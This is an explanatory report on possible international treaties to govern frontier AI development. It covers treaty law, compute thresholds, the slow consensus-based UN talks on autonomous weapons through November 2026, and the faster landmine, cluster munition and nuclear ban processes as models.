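# Treaty options for governing frontier AI development and how quickly they could be negotiated

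## What a treaty on frontier AI is and how one comes into force

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of training and deploying them. A treaty on frontier AI would be a written agreement, binding under international law, in which states accept limits or duties concerning that work. It might, for example, cap the size of the largest training runs or require developers to let outside experts examine a system before its release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that researchers prefer agreements between states to purely national laws because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, harm from AI crosses borders, and competing states may neglect safety.

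As of December 2026, no treaty limiting frontier AI exists. The first binding international treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention, has exemptions for the private sector and for national security, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). In the autumn of 2026, governments and the UN mostly called for work to begin. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start discussing a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). A week later, British prime minister Andy Burnham said he wanted the G20 to agree a compact on AI in 2027, and he conceded that the world could not wait for that year's November summit to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Which treaty design states should want and how soon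 they could bring it into force are still open questions. The answers depend on each other, since a design that needs inspectors takes longer to put into operation than one that needs only a promise.

### What makes an agreement a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for treaties between states. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* adds that the parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties, which is the most important test in practice. A document's title doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is one, for example, but the Rio Declaration of 1992 is a statement of aspirations. To tell whether an AI "compact", "accord"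 or "call" is a treaty, a reader therefore has to look at the text and at what the signatories intended, which the guide notes can be hard to establish.

A state that joins a treaty must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. A political declaration creates no such duty, though a government that ignores one may be shamed. The Paris Call for AI Security looks like such a declaration. According to dpa-AFX, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and he wanted countries to make acceptance of its principles a condition of access to their markets. That would give the call some force, but only through each country's market rules.

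Company pledges are weaker still, because they are not promises to another state. In September 2026, top technology executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* described as focused mainly on self-regulation. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, complains in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but move them as competition intensifies. If a company moves its thresholds, no government has a claim against another government.

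The US executive agreement is the confusing case, because it is binding. In American usage "treaty" means only an agreement that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote. Presidents conclude most international agreements without that vote, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) sorts these executive agreements by the source of the president's authority:

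- a statute that both houses of Congress have passed;
- an earlier treaty that the Senate has approved;
- the president's own constitutional powers.

US international agreements can all be treaties under international law, but the narrower American sense of the word covers only those made with the Senate's advice and consent. Scholars cited by the Congressional Research Service found that this narrower group makes up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era.

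The United States could join a frontier AI treaty through an executive agreement, which does not need the votes of 67 senators. How far a president could go alone is much less clear. The State Department weighs eight factors when it chooses between an executive agreement and a Senate-approved treaty, and courts have not resolved whether the Constitution reserves some subjects for the Senate. An agreement that required private American companies to halt training would probably also need Congress to pass a statute. Congress does learn of executive agreements. The original Case Act required the Secretary of State to send them to Congress within 60 days (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

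### From agenda to inspections

A treaty begins when enough governments agree on a problem for it to solve. In a November 2026 interview in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation dates the first UN discussions of AI to 2013. Governments still haven't agreed on what the problem is, and Goldberg observes that developed and developing countries differ sharply over which risks matter.

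Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts on arms control and studied ten treaties. He concluded that a treaty needs favourable geopolitics and a sense of urgency, which may come from a horrific use of the weapon or from an imminent threat. In most cases, people had also worked on definitions and verification for years, sometimes decades, before official talks opened. This preparation matters for speed because even if a crisis made a treaty politically possible, negotiators would still need a draft. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for their high ratification and compliance, so his study shows what successful treaties had in common but little about whether failed attempts shared those features.

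The next step is a negotiating mandate, the decision by which states authorise talks on a text and fix its subject, legal status and deadline. A topic can stay on the agenda for years without one, as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, have done. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed launching them. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed instead to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said the talks were in their fourteenth year.

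Once diplomats have a mandate, they draft the treaty, mostly in small groups and often late at night. The chair decides who sits in these groups and frequently writes the compromise text. Bennett found that an incompetent or partisan chair makes progress impossible in most circumstances. Poorer states often lack the staff to take part properly. For a frontier AI treaty, drafters would also face the technical task of defining which systems and which computers it covers.

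Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. By default, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. If they choose consensus, one objecting state can hold up adoption. Adoption alone does not oblige any state to carry out the treaty.

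Signing a treaty usually doesn't bind a state to it either. When a treaty requires ratification, a signature expresses willingness to continue the process. In the meantime, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, the signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that signed a cap on training and then rushed through a huge training run would arguably break that duty. The duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. States may also agree that signature alone is enough to bind them. This is the quickest route, but only governments whose domestic law allows it can use it.

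Ratification is a state's final consent to a treaty, normally given after its domestic procedures are complete. If a president sends an AI agreement to the US Senate as a treaty, it goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which has no deadline and may decline to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty the committee has not reported to the full Senate stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. If the committee has reported the treaty but the Senate has not finished considering it when a Congress ends, the committee must report it again.

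On the Senate floor, amendments and reservations need only a simple majority. The final resolution needs two thirds of the senators present and voting, so if all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The formal waiting periods are short, about a day each, and senators often waive them by unanimous consent. The Senate can act within days when almost everyone wants the treaty, but a determined minority or an uninterested committee can delay one indefinitely.

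A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of a treaty provision for itself. Drafters can prohibit reservations. When only a few states negotiated a treaty and each joined on condition that the whole text applies to all, every party must accept a reservation before it takes effect. A treaty among a few AI powers would very likely meet these conditions, so a reservation added by the US Senate could reopen negotiations with the other parties.

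The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force. According to ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, multilateral treaties commonly require a fixed number of states to consent first, and if the text doesn't specify a requirement, all the negotiating states must consent. This can take years. States concluded the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the UN compiled its reference guide.

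States can avoid waiting for a treaty to enter into force by agreeing to apply all or part of it provisionally. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* gives the example of a 1994 agreement on the law of the sea that provided for this. However, a state can normally stop applying the treaty just by giving notice that it will not join.

Entry into force can give inspectors a right of access, but they may still lack the staff, budget, working instruments or list of sites they need to start work. The list usually starts from governments' own declarations, which some treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, make mandatory. Late or false declarations can stall inspections, as can a lack of money at the inspection agency. For frontier AI, the instruments may take the longest to prepare. Bennett found that negotiators of successful treaties often had feasible verification methods before formal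 talks began, but negotiators rushed into an AI treaty by a crisis might not.

### What such a treaty would count

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of data, where a token is a word or part of one. By that rule, training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ FLOP.

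Post-training, which also uses compute, is the further training that turns this raw model into a usable assistant or agent. Suppose a treaty set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer spent 9 × 10²⁵ on the first phase and 2 × 10²⁵ on post-training. The model would exceed the threshold only if both phases counted. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether both should count, and about whether to include the computation used in deployment, when the developer runs the finished model for users. Deployment takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹² per token for the model above. That is trivial for one answer but substantial across millions of users.

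A treaty can also count chips. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. An H100-equivalent is that much capacity on any chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak, a plausible rate for a large job, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. With a tenth of the chips, it would take nearly three years. Some proposals limit chips as well as training runs because a limit on capacity slows a forbidden run even if nobody notices it at the start.

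Most proposals use training compute to decide which models fall under the rules. More compute has tended to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more risk, so compute works as a first filter. It is also practical to police. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier paper that describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so a government can find them, count them and block their sale, whereas access to an algorithm is much harder to restrict.

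A compute threshold goes out of date, though, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Some researchers would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. Treaties are hard to amend that often because, according to the United Nations' guide, an amendment needs the consent of all the parties unless the text provides otherwise. A number fixed in the main text could be outdated before the treaty was in force, so drafters would do better to let a technical body or a regular meeting of the parties change it.

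Few countries hold much of the world's AI computing capacity. Miailhe estimates in The Korea Times that about three quarters of it is in the United States, 15 percent in China and some 5 percent in the European Union. He names no source, so the figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. If they are roughly right, the United States and China hold about nine tenths of the capacity a compute treaty would regulate, and if either refused to join, a large part of it would fall outside the rules.

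## How consensus forums negotiate and why they are slow

A forum that includes both the United States and China would avoid that gap. Most disarmament forums of this kind work by consensus, which means they adopt a decision only if no participating state objects. The chair reads out a proposal, asks for objections and, if there are none, declares it adopted without a vote. Many states that dislike a text let it pass without endorsing it, because objecting openly would lose them goodwill. But any state willing to lose that goodwill, however small, can block a decision that every other state supports.

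### What a single objection can stop

The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance, so an unwilling state can block talks at several stages. It can first object to the agenda, which participants must adopt before a conference can formally begin its work. If the agenda passes, the state can object to the negotiating mandate, and the talks then continue only as discussion. If the mandate passes, the state can object to any word in the draft. Diplomats put disputed words in square brackets, often with an alternative beside them, and remove the brackets only when everyone accepts one version. At the end, the state can still refuse the final report, which records what the conference decided.

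The consensus rule weakens texts because every member must accept them. Suppose 127 of a forum's 128 members would accept a ban on some weapon, but the last would accept only a statement of principles. The ban fails, and the statement is the strongest text that can pass. If the last member would be just as satisfied with no text, the others may have to weaken even the statement to get its agreement.

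Deadlines also weaken the majority's bargaining position, because states that want rules lose more when a conference ends without a result than a state that prefers the status quo. Some governments lower their demands before anyone has objected. Germany's foreign ministry said in November 2026 that it was ready to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, but it did not rule out supporting another mandate if that could win consensus, according to a heise report reposted by HeadTopics as *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*.

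Austria's delegation warned that a poor definition adopted only for the sake of consensus could damage discussions for decades, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. The United States replied that states needed both quality and consensus and could have both. Belgium's delegation later cautioned against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

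### Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The closest a consensus forum has come to AI treaty talks is the discussion of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols restrict weapons such as mines, booby traps and blinding lasers. In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

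Military powers repeatedly kept these discussions from becoming treaty talks. In 2018 the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked progress towards a ban (Busby and Cuthbertson, *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*, 2018). The parties review the convention every five years, and at the December 2021 review conference the same five countries, joined by Japan and India, opposed negotiations (The Japan Times, *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons*, 2021). China said it could accept binding measures once states had agreed on definitions, but the discussions suggested that agreement would be hard to reach. The conference told the experts to continue but set no concrete goals. Afterwards the Swiss delegation regretted that some countries had misused the consensus rule to block changes (Stern, *Internationale Gemeinschaft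 scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*).

In 2023 the parties gave the experts a firmer task, which was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The experts could now draft text that might later go into a treaty, but they could not negotiate the treaty.

Meanwhile, support for negotiations grew. The UN General Assembly can decide by majority, and in December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch in *UN* (2025). By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. These included 66 CCW parties, just over half of all parties to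 the convention.

The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had agreed on a text defining these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the final report as "significantly watered down". According to the heise report, the agreed elements left out requirements that such weapons be traceable, predictable or reliable. States had therefore given up a good deal of content before the review conference opened, without yet getting a mandate to negotiate in return.

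### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference was due to run from Monday 16 to Friday 20 November. In the opening session, Russia objected to the agenda and demanded that the European Union and other observers speak only in a single session at the end of the week. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, suspended the session soon after it started, according to *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. For much of the week the parties had to talk informally behind closed doors. On Thursday Russia asked for changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

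The seven countries that had called for negotiations wanted a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The United States proposed five years. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

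Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that campaigns for a treaty, so he is hardly neutral, but his account of the drafting is the most detailed. The main versions of the mandate were these:

- On Thursday evening, brackets surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" stood as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
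- During Friday night, supporters of a treaty moved to a plain "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then dropped the presumption.
- At about two in the morning, the draft said that states would negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
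- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, no argument at the meeting could have changed his answer, and the supporters' concessions could only bring the text closer to what he was already allowed to accept. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists that states could not leave the table with empty hands. His remark would have helped anyone holding out for a weaker text, because it suggested that other states would accept one rather than leave with nothing.

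Accounts differ on how far the United States and Israel shared in the blocking. An anonymous diplomat said that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations, according to an AFP report that HeadTopics reposted as *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. In the same report, Meyer said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. Thöni said that "some delegations" had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Reuters and heise also list Israel among the opponents of binding rules, while the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times attributes the charge of blocking stronger language to activists.

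These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate opposition to binding rules from opposition to any negotiations. All three countries appear to have opposed binding rules. The evidence that Russia also opposed any negotiations is much stronger than it is for the other two. The American request for five years would have delayed negotiations, whereas Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiations" at all. The evidence that Israel blocked the mandate is thin. Because the decisive sessions were closed, outsiders cannot tell who asked for each change, and a state that opposes a mandate has little reason to say so while another is already objecting.

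Thöni announced the agreement shortly after four on Saturday morning. Governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an instrument and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Switzerland considered it progress that the major military powers would help write a common text at all. But both the experts and the CCW meetings that would have to adopt a protocol work by consensus, so an unwilling state will have at least two more chances to object. Even if everything goes well, a text in late 2028 would come about fourteen years after the first expert meeting, and states would still have to ratify it.

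The procedural dispute also kept the conference from its regular business of reviewing how the parties were carrying out the convention's existing rules.

If the parties had decided by a two-thirds vote, 86 of the 128 could have approved a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the roughly 100 supporters would probably have won. Russia, the United States and Israel would still have been free not to join it.

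### The case for consensus

Defenders of the rule can point to the Chemical Weapons Convention. A 1925 treaty had banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. In 1980 the Geneva forum that is now the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, set up a working group on a full ban. The forum's members did not allow proper negotiations until 1984, and even then they withheld permission for the final drafting. They finished the text in September 1992, twelve years after setting up the group, and opened it for signature in January 1993. The treaty entered into force in April 1997, seventeen years after the work began.

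Negotiators spent much of that time on inspection. The Soviet Union long resisted letting foreign inspectors onto its territory and accepted mandatory short-notice inspections only in 1987. The United States had proposed such inspections in 1984 but later worried about its own military and commercial secrets. Negotiators settled on "managed access", which lets an inspected state cover equipment or remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons. A frontier AI treaty with inspectors in data centres would raise the same difficulty, since developers would want to protect their models and their customers' data.

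The resulting treaty is intrusive. Parties must declare their stocks and the relevant chemical plants, including private ones, and inspectors visit them routinely. A party can also demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory. The treaty agency's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours, so the accused state has no veto. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that parties had declared.

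Consensus alone did not produce this result. By the end of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to get rid of their ageing chemical arsenals, and in 1990 they agreed bilaterally to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the US claim to a right to retaliate with chemical weapons and called for a finished treaty within a year. The conference finished it in sixteen months. A consensus forum can therefore work fairly quickly once the most powerful states have decided what they want. Before the two powers had decided, a majority vote might have produced a text, but it would not have opened Soviet military sites to inspectors.

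The history of the nuclear test ban supports this view. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the same Geneva forum. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, including India, have ratified it, and three decades later it still has not. The treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons avoided this problem because their drafters did not make entry into force depend on the states that opposed them.

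For frontier AI, the case for requiring consensus depends on what the treaty is meant to do. If it caps training, letting the United States or China block the talks mostly brings forward a refusal that would otherwise come at ratification. But a consensus forum gives the same veto to states with hardly any AI computing capacity, whose participation matters much less. The chemical weapons talks show what a treaty can gain by waiting for important objectors, but they give no reason to wait for every objector. A twelve-year delay would also be much more harmful for a technology that changes within months.

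### The Council of Europe's faster treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, moved faster. Its committee on AI first met in April 2022, and its ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. The European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, also took part. China did not, and the Council had expelled Russia a few weeks before the committee's first meeting. The negotiators therefore had fewer opposing interests to reconcile than those in the CCW, and most of them already shared principles on the subject.

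They still accepted a narrow scope to reach agreement. Each party must apply the convention's duties to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, a party can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. A government could therefore join and leave a frontier developer under whatever domestic rules that government considered appropriate. Press reports during the talks attributed this flexibility largely to pressure from the United States and some of its allies.

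The other exemptions matter at least as much for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A limit on training would apply at that stage. The convention also does not set a compute threshold or give international inspectors access to developers.

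The speed of the negotiations does not fully explain this compromise. The same governments might have reached it after five more years, because the United States had a reason to resist binding duties on its companies and the Europeans had a reason to want its signature. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first signatories on 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

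The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. By September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, it had not reached that number. The negotiators had saved time on the text, but ratification in each country was still as slow as for any other treaty.

### The UN's universal track on AI

The UN has begun a broader process open to all its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, both confined to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. Their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other participants together to exchange views, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York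 in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussions, so governments do not have to agree on every word of a joint text, but they also have no commitments to carry out.

Neither body has authority to negotiate a treaty. The panel might still shorten later talks by doing some of the early work on definitions and verification. Bennett found that most successful arms control treaties built on such work. The panel could not do all of it, because a treaty on frontier systems would probably have to address military uses, which the panel does not cover.

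At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November, Guterres went further and called for talks on an AI risk framework. He was asking for the subject to be put on the agenda. He did not specify a binding text for governments to negotiate or a deadline for finishing, and a secretary-general cannot issue a negotiating mandate himself.

The General Assembly could issue a negotiating mandate, by majority vote if necessary. The United States and China could then stay away from the talks or refuse to sign the result, as could opponents of an autonomous weapons treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor and the governments willing to propose such a vote will have to pursue it.

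## How campaigners and willing states negotiated treaties outside consensus forums

Governments that wanted bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons stopped waiting for objectors to agree and negotiated a treaty on each without them. In this fast-track process, willing states and campaigners set a deadline and work outside consensus forums, so no participant has a veto. States that oppose the treaty can decline to take part, but then it doesn't bind them. Supporters respond that a ban stigmatizes the weapon, which restrains even governments that never join. The landmine ban is the oldest of the three treaties and the best test of that claim.

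### The landmine ban

In the early 1990s antipersonnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them or comes close, were maiming civilians in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia. The parties to the CCW revised their rules on mines by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed to restrictions but not a ban. According to a 2022 history of all three processes by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa that October, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. This is a participant's account, because Human Rights Watch co-founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

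Canada ran the process with a core group that included Austria, Norway, Mexico and South Africa. States met in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels in the first half of 1997, which gave other governments several chances to influence the draft before the final talks in Oslo in September. To take full part in Oslo, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to negotiate a ban by the end of the year, and anyone else could only observe.

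This declaration probably mattered more than the voting rule, because it had already kept out most of the governments that opposed any ban. Delegates in Oslo could change the draft by a two-thirds majority, but they never held a vote. Human Rights Watch thinks the prospect of a vote still made governments more flexible, which is plausible.

The United States took part in the Oslo talks and tried to narrow the treaty, asking for a geographical exception, looser definitions and terms that would have delayed entry into force. Campaigners, who also attended the talks, lobbied against these requests, and the other delegations rejected them. One American negotiator reportedly called the talks "a free for all". The other states could let the United States leave without offering it the concessions that a consensus forum would have required, and it has never joined the treaty.

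Delegates adopted the text of the Mine Ban Treaty in September, and more than 120 states signed it in Ottawa in December. The treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Parties get four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states to enter into force, so no single state could block it by refusing to ratify, as several have done with the nuclear test ban.

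### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many smaller explosives, some of which fail to go off and stay on the ground like mines. After Israel used them heavily in Lebanon in 2006, several governments asked the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to start negotiations on them, but others refused. Norway announced its own negotiating process on the last day of the conference. At a meeting in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states endorsed a declaration that set the end of 2008 as the deadline for a treaty.

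Norway's core group (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru) wrote the drafts itself. It incorporated suggestions after each conference and avoided the bracketed alternatives that clutter texts in UN forums. At the final talks in Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions without a vote. More than half of the world's stockpilers had taken part in the process. The United States had not taken part but still influenced the text, because several of its allies wanted to keep fighting alongside American forces. Article 21 of the convention allows them to do so even if those forces use cluster munitions.

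States negotiated the nuclear ban through the UN General Assembly instead. Governments without nuclear weapons had lost patience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose review conferences also work by consensus. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on the human consequences of nuclear explosions in 2013 and 2014. An Assembly working group then recommended negotiations, and the Assembly voted to hold them in December 2016, by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions.

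The nuclear-armed states stayed away. The remaining delegations negotiated for one week in March 2017 and three in June and July. They finished quickly because they already agreed on the aim and had spent several years preparing. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. It was the only one of the three treaties put to a vote, and under a consensus rule the Dutch objection would have stopped it. Because the talks were held inside the UN, campaigners could attend the open sessions but not the closed meetings where delegates settled the wording.

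| Treaty | Process launched | Text adopted | Ratifications required | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | 18 September 1997 | 40 | 1 March 1999 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | 30 May 2008 | 30 | 1 August 2010 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | December 2016 | 7 July 2017 | 50 | 22 January 2021 |

### Who stayed out, and who does the checking

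The United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three treaties. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counted 35 states outside the Mine Ban Treaty in November 2026, including India, Israel, Myanmar and North Korea. As of 2022, 47 countries with stocks of cluster munitions had not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban treaty, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend its negotiation.

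All three treaties have limited verification. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty report every year on their stocks and minefields. If one party doubts another, it can request an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and a meeting of the parties can send a fact-finding mission by majority vote. But the treaty has no permanent inspectors, and Greece and Ukraine still hold mines they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010, respectively. The cluster munitions convention also relies on reports and requests for explanation. The nuclear ban requires members without nuclear weapons to keep the international safeguards they already have. If a nuclear-armed state joined, its disarmament would be verified by an authority that the parties would choose later.

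Campaigners do much of the checking on compliance themselves. The landmine campaign has published a yearly survey since 1999. Ukraine stated in its official report of April 2025 that the country did not produce antipersonnel mines, but that year's survey, ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), found social media posts in which Ukrainian groups showed mines they had made with 3D printers for drones to drop. This kind of monitoring works because a minefield leaves casualties and fragments that outsiders can photograph.

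### The evidence for stigma

If stigma works on states outside a treaty, they should stop making, selling or using the banned weapon, and some have. According to ICBL-CMC, more than 50 states once produced antipersonnel mines and as many as 40 have stopped, including four that never joined the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. The 2025 survey listed twelve remaining producers, four of which appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to help anyone do what the treaty forbids, except on the Korean Peninsula.

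The American example is limited evidence of the treaty's influence. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused the halt. The same public revulsion may have produced both. American policy has also changed with the president and the war. The Monitor took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 and removed it again in 2022. In late 2024 President Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine despite his own policy. The Trump administration reversed earlier limits on mines in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

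Stigma seems to have done very little to restrain states at war. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and the Monitor has recorded mine use by Myanmar's armed forces every year since 1999. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2022 that no party to the cluster munitions convention had reportedly used the weapons since its adoption and that many states outside it were phasing them out. But Russia and Ukraine, which are not parties, have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Human Rights Watch also credits the nuclear ban with strengthening norms but does not point to a change in any nuclear arsenal.

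Casualty figures are poor evidence of whether the landmine treaty worked. Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026) gives about 25,000 victims in 1999 and 3,300 in 2013, while Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 in 2025. These numbers rise and fall with wars, and they include people hurt by other leftover explosives. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. The treaty did change how its own members behaved. They destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 of them finished clearing their territory. This greatly benefited people living near those minefields, and it didn't require Russia or the United States to join.

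The record suggests that stigma makes a weapon less attractive to governments that can do without it, but there is much less evidence that it restrains governments that think they need the weapon. Most of the data comes from the campaign itself, which has a strong incentive to find success, although it has been frank about the failures.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, no state had left the Mine Ban Treaty. That March, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving because military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland followed in April. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice. The Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits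 from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million landmines and that Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028.

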